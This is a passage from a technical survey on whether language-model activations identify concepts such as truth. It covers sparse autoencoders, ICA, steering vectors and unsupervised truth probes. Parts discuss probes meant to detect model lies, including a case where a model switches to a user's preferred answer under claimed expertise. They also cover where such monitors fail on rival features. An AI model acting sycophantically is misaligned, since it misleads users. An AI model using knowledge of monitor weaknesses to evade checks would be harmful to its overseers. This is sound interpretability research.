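The diversity condition is mild for language models. GPT-2 Small has 768 activation coordinates and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and randomly initialised token vectors almost never all lie in a smaller subspace. A classifier with two outputs and two activation coordinates would fail the condition because it has only one difference vector. Its predictions determine the activation along that vector and leave the perpendicular part undetermined.

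The theorem covers only the last layer and only models whose predictions match exactly. Nielsen and colleagues showed that a near match doesn't guarantee linearly similar representations. In practice, linear similarity still tends to rise with better training. The researchers trained pairs of image models and measured the average correlation between their representations after the best linear alignment. The correlation increased during training, with more data and with wider networks. They also compared four GPT-2 models on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers were much more alike than three earlier layers, as the theory would suggest. But the four models differ in size and in their predictions, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

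### Concepts as log posteriors

This theorem compares two models without relating either to the factors behind the text. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) adds these factors. It assumes that a set of discrete concepts c generates both the context x and the next token y, and that x and y are independent given c. The concepts must therefore include everything in the context that helps predict the next token, including grammar. The concepts may depend on each other in any way.

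The theorem states that, approximately,

f(x) = A [log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b,

where i runs over all combinations of concept values. Each entry in the list is a log posterior, the logarithm of a combination's probability given the context. There are four conditions:

1. The diversity condition holds.
2. The context and the next token together almost determine the concepts.
3. Replacing one of the tokens in the diversity condition with another hardly changes the probabilities of the concepts.
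4. The same replacement hardly changes the log posteriors when the context is also known.

The third condition requires the differences p(cᵢ | yⱼ) − p(cᵢ | y₀) to be small, but the matrix A contains these same differences. The condition therefore shrinks both the error and the part of the formula that carries the concepts.

For example, suppose truth is the only concept, half of all statements are true, and the next token is one of two equally common words. The first word follows 55% of true statements and 45% of false ones. If the activation has a single coordinate, it is proportional to the log odds of the two words, which the theorem approximates as 0.1 times the log odds of truth.

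| Probability of truth given the context | Theorem's approximation | Actual log odds of the words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

If we make the words less informative, as the theorem requires, both columns shrink together. The error goes to zero, but the approximation in the last row is still more than twice the actual value. In this example, the activation is almost exactly linear in the probability of truth, not in its logarithm. A linear probe could read truth from the activation in either case, so this example casts more doubt on the logarithmic form than on linear readability.

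Even if the formula were exact and we knew A, we usually couldn't invert it. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have over a million combinations, far more than the few thousand coordinates of a typical activation vector.

The theorem implies that if two texts differ in one yes-or-no concept, their activations should differ along a direction specific to that concept, and a linear classifier for the concept should align with that direction. Liu and colleagues tested this on 27 concepts by computing the difference directions, training the classifiers, and taking the product of every direction with every classifier. In Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek-R1 models, each classifier aligned well with its own concept's direction and poorly with the others.

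This support is weaker than it looks because the classifiers learned from the same pairs that supplied the directions, so some alignment was inevitable. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would also be nearly perpendicular by chance anyway. The result fits the theorem, but it would also fit most other accounts in which concepts are linearly readable.

### Sparse autoencoders and repeated training runs

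The usual tool for separating concepts without labels is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder has one direction per feature and reconstructs the vector by adding up the directions of the active features. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features.

Choosing the sparsest explanation of an activation can pick out the wrong features. Suppose the model uses three feature directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and the first two features are active with strength 1. The activation is (1, 1), but the third feature alone, with strength 1.41, gives the same vector, so a method that prefers sparsity would choose it instead. Classical guarantees for sparse methods exclude such cases by requiring the directions to be nearly perpendicular. *Understanding AI from the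 Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, says this requirement is unlikely to hold in large language models. It also describes feature absorption, where a general feature such as "starts with S" fails to activate on the word "short" because a feature specific to that word already includes part of the general feature's direction.

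If sparsity singled out the model's own features, SAEs trained separately on the same model should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. SAEs that penalise the total size of the feature values were more stable than the newer TopK SAEs, which fix the number of active features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which includes SAEs trained on as little as 1% of the baseline's data, also concludes that good functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

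In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another run. Stable features, those likely to recur, carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface forms. In a synthetic model with known factors, different runs recovered the same small subspace but divided it into different directions, so the unstable features weren't pure noise. This resembles block identifiability, where a group of factors is recoverable but its individual members aren't.

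A feature can be both stable and interpretable without being a true factor. If every run returned a feature that was the sum of truth and popularity, people might agree on a label such as "well-known facts". Barez and colleagues recommend presenting SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the true features.

### ICA on activations

Predictions can't determine which of the linear maps is correct, but the distribution of the activations might. If the concepts were independent, non-Gaussian and linearly mixed, linear ICA would recover them up to order, sign and scale. Nelson and colleagues found that ICA brought separately trained copies of a small language model into closer agreement. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) studied what the components represent by running FastICA on a million activation vectors from each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B.

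The standard algorithm often failed to converge. Liu and Han divided each vector by its length to limit the influence of outliers, and accepted a layer if 95% of its components had converged. If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again. The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers passed before any halving.

| Activations | All components must settle | 95% of components must settle |
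|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 2 | 6 |
| Vectors divided by their length | 8 | 10 |

Part of the rise from 2 to 10 therefore comes from a looser definition of success. Convergence also doesn't show whether the premises of the ICA theorem hold, since FastICA looks for non-Gaussian directions in any data. Dividing by length is nonlinear, so even if the original activations were a linear mixture of independent factors, the rescaled ones generally wouldn't be.

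Liu and Han then checked whether people could interpret the components. Annotators examined 150 randomly chosen components, 50 per model, and could label 142, including 127 with high confidence. A second expert tested those 127 labels with prompts that should or shouldn't activate the component, and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported. For instance, a GPT-2 component labelled "gaming language" scored 21.5 on a sentence of advice about fighting a dragon and 0.2 on a similarly worded sentence about dinner. The audit covered only ICA components, so it doesn't show how many random directions or SAE features would pass the same test.

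More than half of the labels described single words or short phrases. Components with heavier tails tended to need less preceding text to activate, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 across the three models. A truth feature would depend on a whole statement, so I expect it to be among the components with lighter tails, which are harder to label.

Liu and Han compared ICA with publicly released SAEs on two tests from the SAEBench benchmark. One test selects the few features that best separate labelled classes of text and trains a probe only on them. Averaged over eight data sets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with the SAEs and better than principal component analysis, which looks for directions of high variance. The other test removes the features most associated with one class and checks whether the probe for that class loses more accuracy than the probes for other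 classes. ICA did better when a small or moderate number of features were removed, while the SAEs matched or beat it when more were removed. Both tests use labels to choose the features, so they measure how concentrated the information is, not whether a method could identify the right feature without labels.

ICA and SAEs also find partly different directions. For each component in the audit sample, Liu and Han looked for the SAE direction most closely aligned with it. The median cosine similarity was between 0.42 and 0.44 in the three models, where 1 means identical directions. Individual matches ranged from about 0.1 to about 0.7. Both methods produce directions that people can interpret, so we can't use interpretability to decide which decomposition, if either, is right.

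### Unmixing with a sparsity prior

*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tries to undo the mixing, and is by much of the team that proved the log-posterior theorem. It assumes that the context almost determines the concepts. The activations can then be approximated by a linear mixture of each concept's own log posteriors, without considering every combination of concepts. Twenty yes-or-no concepts therefore contribute 40 terms instead of over a million. The theorem still requires a version of the condition that replacing one token with another barely changes the concepts.

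They acknowledge that inverting this mixture is ill-posed because many solutions give the same activations. To choose one, they train an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty. An ordinary SAE penalises the feature values themselves, but here the values are log-probabilities, so a value of 0 means that the model is certain of the concept. They therefore penalise an approximate exponential of each value, which corresponds to the probability. This prior suits yes-or-no concepts imperfectly because the probabilities of "yes" and "no" always add up to 1. If the model is confident about every concept, half of the 40 probabilities are close to 1 in every context.

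For each of the same 27 concepts, the evaluation measured how closely an unsupervised feature followed the output of a supervised classifier. The best version of the method had average correlations of roughly 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for SAEs. On 113 classification data sets with few training examples, it often scored higher than the SAEs, but the differences weren't statistically significant. It also did better on nearly all of eight data sets whose test examples differed systematically from the training examples.

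These correlations suggest that the method brings some features closer to concepts people already had in mind. The classifiers used as the standard only estimate what the model represents.

### Recovering only chosen concepts

Finding truth doesn't require recovering every other factor. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem for this narrower goal. It assumes that the data are x = f(s), where s is the latent vector and f is differentiable and one-to-one. The factors needn't be independent. A simple concept is a direction a in the latent space, and its value is a·s.

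The analyst needs a base data set and several filtered versions of it. Filtering on a concept keeps the examples whose value for that concept, measured with Gaussian noise, equals a chosen target. The theorem requires the concepts' directions to be linearly independent, and the filters to vary enough in which concepts they use and at which targets. For every pair of concepts, each must have a data set that filters on it but not on the other. The data then determine each concept's value, except for the order of the concepts and the scale and shift of each. For n concepts, n + 2 data sets, including the base, are typically enough, however many other factors there are. For example, about seven data sets would be enough for five concepts in a 1,000-dimensional latent space.

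With a single concept, the argument is the same subtraction that the theorems on auxiliary variables use. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in the filter. Filtering at the target b multiplies the density by a term proportional to exp(−(b − a·s)²/2σ²). Subtracting the log densities of two data sets with targets b₁ and b₂ leaves

(b₁ − b₂)(a·s)/σ² + a constant.

The analyst can recover the concept's value, up to scale and shift, without knowing which concepts each data set was filtered on. But recovering truth requires that something has already sorted the statements by truth, so the filter may again amount to a truth label.

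In simulations with two to four chosen concepts and up to eight latent dimensions, the recovered values had mean correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 with the true ones. Rajendran and colleagues also applied their ideas to LLaMA 7B, using labelled pairs of true and false answers to shift its activations towards truthful ones. Accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 25.7% to 29.5%. An existing method that adds the average difference between true and false answers reached 28.8% and changed the model's predictions less. The LLaMA experiment assumes that the model represents truth linearly, so it isn't evidence that the theorem's conditions hold in LLaMA.

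### What steering can identify

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different vectors could have the same effect, so showing that a vector makes answers more truthful doesn't establish that it is the model's truth direction.

The proof uses a linear approximation. Adding a small multiple αv of a steering vector v to the activations changes the model's logits (the scores it converts into token probabilities) by about αJ(x)v, where J(x) is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activations. If J(x)v₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves its effect on the logits unchanged to first order. The stated assumptions are that the layers are smooth, the prompts are varied enough, and steering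 can affect the output.

These assumptions don't guarantee that v₀ exists. The Jacobian also changes with the prompt, and the two vectors are equivalent in general only if the same v₀ works for all prompts. At the last layer, the diversity condition rules out v₀, because a vector that left all logit differences unchanged would have to be perpendicular to M linearly independent vectors in an M-dimensional space, so it would be zero. The result therefore holds only if v₀ exists, and any such ambiguity must come from earlier layers.

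Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on five traits, including truthfulness. For each trait, they computed a steering vector from 50 pairs of prompts, added random vectors perpendicular to it, and scored the model's outputs with automatic classifiers. The scores changed by an average of 0.119 standard deviations for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, both below 0.2, the conventional threshold for a negligible effect. But in a separate test, the change reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifier scores for these two traits.

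For truthfulness in Qwen, steering with v moved the logits by a distance of 113, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 118. A vector with no effect on the output would have moved them by about zero. Replacing v with a random vector of equal length changes the activations about √2 times as much as adding a vector of that length, so we would expect adding a perpendicular vector to move the logits about 0.71 times as far as the replacement does, even if perpendicular vectors had no special property. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that the perpendicular shift was smaller, but in Qwen the ratio was 0.67 to 0.73, close to what we would expect. In Llama the ratios were lower, between 0.47 and 0.68.

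Venkatesh and Kurapath also used the variance of the activations over 200 prompts to estimate how much of the activation space has no effect on the outputs. But 200 vectors can span at most 200 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, even if the model uses the others, and a direction with little variance may still affect the output. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether the low-variance directions match the ones in their proof.

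The experiments show that a coarse truthfulness score often can't distinguish between steering vectors, even when they produce different token probabilities. A vector that raises the score influences the model, but calling it the truth direction would require other evidence.

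## What searches for truth in activations have found

A statement and its negation can't both be true. In 2022, researchers used this fact to search activations for truth without labels, and the search worked fairly well on standard data sets. Later work showed that many features other than truth satisfy the same constraint. Studies using probes trained with labels have also left it unclear whether models have one truth direction or several.

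### Contrast-consistent search

A contrast pair is two texts with the same question and opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two is true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a linear probe that gives the two texts opposite values.

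The two texts also differ in a more obvious way, since one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the method normalises the activations. It subtracts the average activation of all "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. The probe then computes

p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b),

where φ(x) is the normalised activation vector, θ and b are the probe's weights and offset, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. After normalisation, the average of θ·φ(x) + b is b in both groups. The probe therefore can't be above 0.5 for every "Yes" text and below 0.5 for every "No" text, because b would have to be both positive and negative.

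Training minimises the average over all questions of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²,

where x⁺ is the "Yes" text and x⁻ is the "No" text. The first term rewards consistency, meaning that the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second rewards confidence. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, cost 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Without the second term, a probe could output 0.5 for everything at no cost, and without the first, it could output 0 for everything.

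The answer is "Yes" if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5. As with other unsupervised methods, the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings and reported the more accurate one, a choice that uses a small amount of label information. They suggest that conjunctions could identify the "true" end without labels, since the conjunction of a true statement and a false one is false.

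They tested six models on ten data sets covering topics such as movie reviews, common sense and reading comprehension. The table leaves out one model that had been trained on nine of those data sets.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| The model's own answers, rebalanced to half "Yes" and half "No" | 67.2% | 6.1 |
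| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Probe trained with labels | 83.7% | 2.4 |

In another test, the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's rebalanced answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was encouraging evidence that a probe could recover the right answer when the model's output was wrong, though it came from a single model.

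### Two theorems about the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe for truth needn't have a lower loss than a probe for something else. Their first theorem shows that, for any function h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has zero loss, and its answers are the values of h.

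The proof only requires substitution. The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the confidence term is zero because either h or 1 − h is 0. Suppose h is 1 when a question mentions an animal. The probe then answers "Yes" to every question about animals and "No" to all the others, with perfect consistency and confidence. For 1,000 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible functions h, all with zero loss. (A real probe can only approach zero, because σ never quite reaches 0 or 1.)

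The second theorem covers probes that aren't perfectly confident. Given any probe p and any classifier g, we can replace both of p's outputs with 1 minus their value on every question where p and g disagree. The new probe answers every question as g does and has the same loss as p.

This requires a small correction to the loss. The original confidence term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Replacing outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 with 0.1 and 0.8, for example, lowers the original loss from 0.05 to 0.02. Farquhar and colleagues found no good reason for this asymmetry, so they take the minimum over p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which makes the loss 0.02 in both cases.

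They compare their result to the 2019 impossibility theorem for disentanglement. But the false factors in that theorem produce exactly the same data as the true ones, whereas the rival classifiers here only achieve the same loss. Other information in the activations might still distinguish these classifiers from one that tracks truth.

Farquhar and colleagues also concede that their theorems prove that arbitrary probes with optimal loss exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. Linear probes are less limited on small data sets. With 4,096 activation coordinates, a linear probe can usually reproduce any mixture of "Yes" and "No" labels on up to about 2,000 questions, although a memorised labelling wouldn't carry over to new ones. The probe that training finds depends on inductive biases, which the researchers studied by experiment.

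### Banana, Shed and Alice

Their clearest results came from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. In the first experiment, the prompts contained movie reviews, and the two answers were "positive" and "negative". The researchers ended both texts with the word "Banana" in a random half of the contrast pairs and with "Shed" in the other half.

They tested CCS and two simpler methods that use the differences between the two activations in each pair. One was principal component analysis (PCA), and the other was k-means, which sorts the differences into two clusters. With the original prompts, all three methods classified the reviews well. With the added words, their accuracy fell to chance (50%). PCA and k-means instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy. The 50 CCS runs differed only in the probe's random starting weights, and a substantial number of them separated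 the two words with 100% accuracy. Probes trained with labels still classified the reviews well, so the activations did contain the right answer.

The word "Banana" appears in both texts but still affects the comparison between them. If it added the same vector to both activations, the subtraction would remove it. The model must therefore combine the word with the answer, so that the difference between "positive" and "negative" depends on which word follows.

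The second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, which was positive or negative at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. For an instruction-tuned version of T5, the researchers had to repeat her opinion five times to get this effect. They also note that the probes may have detected only whether the answer repeated the word in Alice's opinion, which still would not make them truth probes.

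In a subtler version, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion of the text. The task was to identify a text's topic, and the examples showed Alice answering wrongly whenever the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS runs predicted Alice's wrong answer, though they were mostly right on other texts. PCA and k-means kept giving the right answer on both kinds of text.

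The effects also varied between data sets and models. In the Banana and Shed test on topic classification, PCA and k-means still found the right answer for Chinchilla, and the instruction-trained T5 was generally less affected. These experiments show that a method can find a rival feature instead of the right answer if that feature is prominent enough, but they don't measure how often this happens on ordinary data.

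The consistency loss may have contributed little even when CCS succeeded. PCA doesn't use this loss, yet it agreed with CCS more often than two independent methods with the same accuracy would. (Two independent methods that are each 80% accurate would agree on 68% of questions.) Scott Emmons had earlier calculated from the 2022 results that PCA was 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. Most of the success probably came from the contrast pairs and from the right answer being prominent in the chosen data.

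Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more logical constraints, such as rules for conjunctions, would exclude features that track random words but not features that represent other people's beliefs. Representing what authors believe helps a language model predict their text, and a flat-earther's beliefs can be as logically consistent as an astronomer's. Burns has suggested that there may be few features that represent beliefs, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because internet text reflects the views of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

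### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for labels instead of a direction. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, uses the model's output probabilities and never looks at its activations, but it faces the same problem of choosing truth over its rivals. It tries to maximise

U = αP − I.

P measures how well the model predicts each label from all the other labelled examples, as a sum of log probabilities. I counts logical contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between them. The method starts with about eight random labels and then labels or relabels one example at a time. It repairs contradictions as it goes and usually keeps changes that raise the score. Researchers can then train the model on the resulting labels.

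For mathematics problems, the logical rule is that two different answers to a question can't both be true. If a question has one right answer and two different wrong ones, swapping "true" and "false" would label both wrong answers true, which breaks the rule. The rule therefore helps determine which label is which. It still permits a labelling in which every answer is false, and only P could count against that.

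The results were much better than those of CCS. Using pretrained Llama 3 models, Wen and colleagues matched the accuracy of training on correct labels for school mathematics and for TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions. Their method beat training on crowd workers' labels at judging which of two answers was more helpful and harmless. It also identified which of two blog posts had a male author 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human annotators.

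The researchers then designed a task on which they expected the method to fail. They generated pairs of poems and always labeled the one that mentioned the sun as better. The prompt only asked which poem was better, and nobody could have inferred this preference from the poems. The method did no better than guessing. This illustrates a general limit of the method, which can only recover concepts that are already natural to the model for the question. Wen and colleagues call such concepts salient. Truth was apparently salient enough in their mathematics and misconception data, but the poem test doesn't show what would happen if another concept were more salient.

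### Rivals in more realistic data

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested that case in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They compared CCS and PCA with several other methods, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B. Instead of internal coherence maximisation, they used bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels some examples and those labelled examples go into its next prompt. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that this gives labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. They also tested easy-to-hard probes, which are trained on labels from an easy task and then applied to a harder one.

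The mathematics data came from GSM8K, a collection of school math problems. Each prompt showed one correct and one incorrect solution, and the researchers added an irrelevant feature to one of them at random. Other data sets already contained a competing feature. One had political statements labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning, and another had online comments labeled separately for toxicity and sexual explicitness.

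| Data and question | Rival feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which solution is correct? | A professor agrees with one | Most methods lost over 10 percentage points |
| Which solution is correct? | One has extra punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points |
| Which solution is correct? | One is in the past or future tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| Is the political statement accurate? | Political leaning | All methods except ensembles of PCA probes followed leaning more than accuracy |
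| Is the comment sexually explicit? | Toxicity | All methods except bootstrapped prompting followed toxicity about as much or more |

When the prompt asked about political leaning instead of accuracy, every method followed political leaning, as it should. The methods therefore mostly returned political leaning whichever question the prompt asked. Canavan and colleagues explain this by salience, but they infer a feature's salience from the same results, so their account is more a description than an independent explanation.

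They tried two remedies. First, they combined many probes in the hope that at least one tracks truth. The ensembles used 128 or 256 random directions or principal components, weighted by how well each probe agreed with the others. Second, they added a small amount of supervision, either by training a probe on the CCS loss plus labels from an easy task, or by weighting the probes in an ensemble by their accuracy on that task. Both remedies sometimes helped, as the PCA ensembles did on political statements, but neither was reliable. A third idea, normalising each cluster of activations separately, made no appreciable difference when a professor endorsed one of the solutions.

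Unbalanced data caused further problems. If every claim in the training set is correct, the text that ends in "True" is always the true one, so the normalisation that removes the answer word should remove truth too. CCS and PCA did much worse in this case, but they did as well as usual or better when every claim was incorrect, even though the same argument applies. Canavan and colleagues also tested the methods on sequences of computer commands, where a monitor might have to learn mostly from safe examples. With 99% or 100% safe examples, the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use these examples, reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the larger Llama 3.1 70B. No other result exceeded 0.75.

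Finally, the researchers mixed mathematics with political opinions that are neither correct nor incorrect. A good method would give the opinions middling scores. All the label-free and easy-to-hard methods were nearly as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. The researchers admit that this mixture is artificial, and CCS was partly separating the two data sets.

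Such failures are hard to notice. Someone who needs a label-free method usually has no labels to test it with, and a probe for political leaning can be as consistent and confident as a probe for truth.

### Labelled probes and different kinds of truth

Labels make it easier to study what the activations contain. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on five kinds of statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. In Llama 3.3 70B, each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on and generally worked on the other four.

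They worked poorly on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the sycophancy data, the model gave one answer to a science question when asked neutrally but switched to the user's preferred answer when the user claimed expertise. In the other data set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies because those statements violated the user's expectations.

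A single probe trained on all the data sets combined did well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist but that training on one kind of data fails to find them. They propose that directions of every degree of generality coexist, from those that work on every kind of statement to those that work on only one.

The joint probe's success is limited evidence for a general truth feature, because a joint probe can work without one. If a model had three perpendicular truth directions, one for each of three kinds of statements, and no general direction, the sum of the three, (1, 1, 1), would separate true from false statements of every kind. A better test is whether a probe works on a kind of statement it never trained on. The probes that transfer between the five kinds of truth pass this test, but the joint probe's success on sycophancy doesn't, because its training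 data included sycophancy.

The dishonesty data set poses a further problem because its true statements are labeled as lies. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would have an AUROC of 0 on it. The joint probe must therefore rank true statements above false ones in most of the data, but below them when the user has asked for dishonesty. This ranking is closer to honesty in context than to literal truth, and it also resembles compliance with instructions, the alternative that von Klinski and colleagues tested.

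Ying and colleagues also studied how to compare probes. Earlier work had found that truth directions from different tasks were nearly perpendicular by the ordinary cosine, and had taken this as evidence for separate notions of truth. But the ordinary cosine gives equal weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary. They instead use

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the two probe directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. For example, the directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92. If the first coordinate has a variance of 100 and the second has a variance of 0.01, the new measure is 0.995, because the two probes give almost the same scores.

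This measure predicted how well probes transferred between data sets with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is not very surprising, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data. If one probe is nearly perfect on those data, a probe that correlates highly with it must also be accurate. Still, the result means that nearly perpendicular probes don't prove that a model has several kinds of truth.

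### Negated statements

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on negated statements was about 0, so it ranked nearly all the false ones above the true ones. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement.

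A model by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler helps to explain the reversal. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Apart from an average for each data set, the activation is approximately

τ t_G + τp t_P,

where t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a direction whose meaning reverses with negation. Affirmative true and false statements differ by 2(t_G + t_P), so a probe trained on them points roughly along t_G + t_P. Negated true and false statements differ by 2(t_G − t_P), and the probe separates them by

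2(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²).

If t_P is longer than t_G, this is negative and the probe gets negated statements backwards. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about a third, and in the middle layers t_G explained more than t_P.

The product τp is the truth of the underlying claim, ignoring the word "not". In the earlier example about negation, independence alone could not exclude this rival to truth. This model seems to represent both, with the rival dominating in earlier layers and truth in later ones. Poulis and colleagues suggest that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found a two-dimensional truth representation because they examined a layer in the middle of this transition.

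### Predicting truth from wording

A probe can also look successful because the wording of the statements predicts their labels. Garg tested for this on the data sets that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had used to argue for a linear truth direction. Garg trained classifiers on the frequencies of words and short strings of characters, without a language model. The classifiers were close to chance on most of the data sets, but they reached 99% and 97% accuracy on two sets of number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than").

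The stricter test is to train on one data set and test on another. The table compares the wording classifiers with Marks and Tegmark's published probes for two sizes of Llama 2.

| Training data → test data | Wording only | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both number sets → Spanish–English translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities, plain and negated → negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
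| Cities → negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" → "smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

The first two rows are good evidence for a truth representation that doesn't depend on topic, because surface wording couldn't have helped. But in the last row, the probe for the 13B model got almost every answer wrong, much as a classifier that relies on the numbers would. A large first number suggests that a "larger than" statement is true and that a "smaller than" statement is false, so such a classifier gets every answer wrong when the comparison changes.

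These figures may also partly explain why Canavan and colleagues' easy-to-hard probes performed poorly. Their easy task was the "larger than" data set, so a probe could have learned it without learning truth. But when they added other data sets in preliminary tests, performance was similar.

### One general direction or several narrow ones

The best evidence for a general truth direction is transfer that neither wording nor shared topics can explain. Probes trained on number comparisons worked on translations, and probes trained on definitions worked on fiction and ethics. A direction can also handle negation if researchers fit it to both affirmative and negated statements. *Social Priors* (2026) reports one for Qwen3-32B with an AUROC of 1.0 on each kind separately. Further training of the model didn't degrade it.

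The evidence for narrower directions comes mostly from harder tasks and from social pressure. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on these statements, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Probes trained on arithmetic with one operation also did much worse on problems with two or three. In these cases the model may not have worked out the answer by the last token, so there would be little truth for a probe to find. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports a similar pattern in small models, where a single direction loses more information compared with a full linear probe when the model knows fewer of the facts.

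Missing knowledge can't explain every failure. When the question "Is the following correct?" was added before a simple fact, probes trained with the question had directions almost perpendicular to those trained without it, and at some layers the old probes were much less accurate. Poulis and colleagues used the ordinary cosine, which can exaggerate such differences, but the loss of accuracy doesn't depend on that measure. The question also helped in some cases. Probes trained on two-operation arithmetic transferred weakly to simple facts without the question, but reached a mean AUROC of 0.96 with it.

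Sycophancy is also hard to explain by missing knowledge, because the model gave a different answer when nobody pressured it. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models. Probes trained on four kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version. Training a base model to be an assistant may therefore separate sycophantic lies from other falsehoods, which would make a truth direction from ordinary facts less useful for detecting sycophantic lies.

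Ying and colleagues looked for narrow directions by removing the directions that worked across all data sets and then training new probes on each data set alone. These probes were accurate on their own data and near chance elsewhere. A probe that picked up an accidental pattern in one data set would behave the same way. The researchers acknowledge that their statements, many of which another language model wrote, may contain such patterns.

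Ying and colleagues therefore also tested whether the directions affect the model's answers. In Llama 8B, steering along the narrow directions raised the log odds of a correct answer over an incorrect one by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered them by 0.07. Both effects are small, multiplying the odds by about 1.05 and 0.93. The test used only factual questions, which favours directions learned from facts over the general direction, which also had to cover sycophancy. They suggest that the general direction may be a sum of narrower ones that is useful for detecting falsehoods but that the model doesn't use to produce its answers.

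## Which conditions could single out truth

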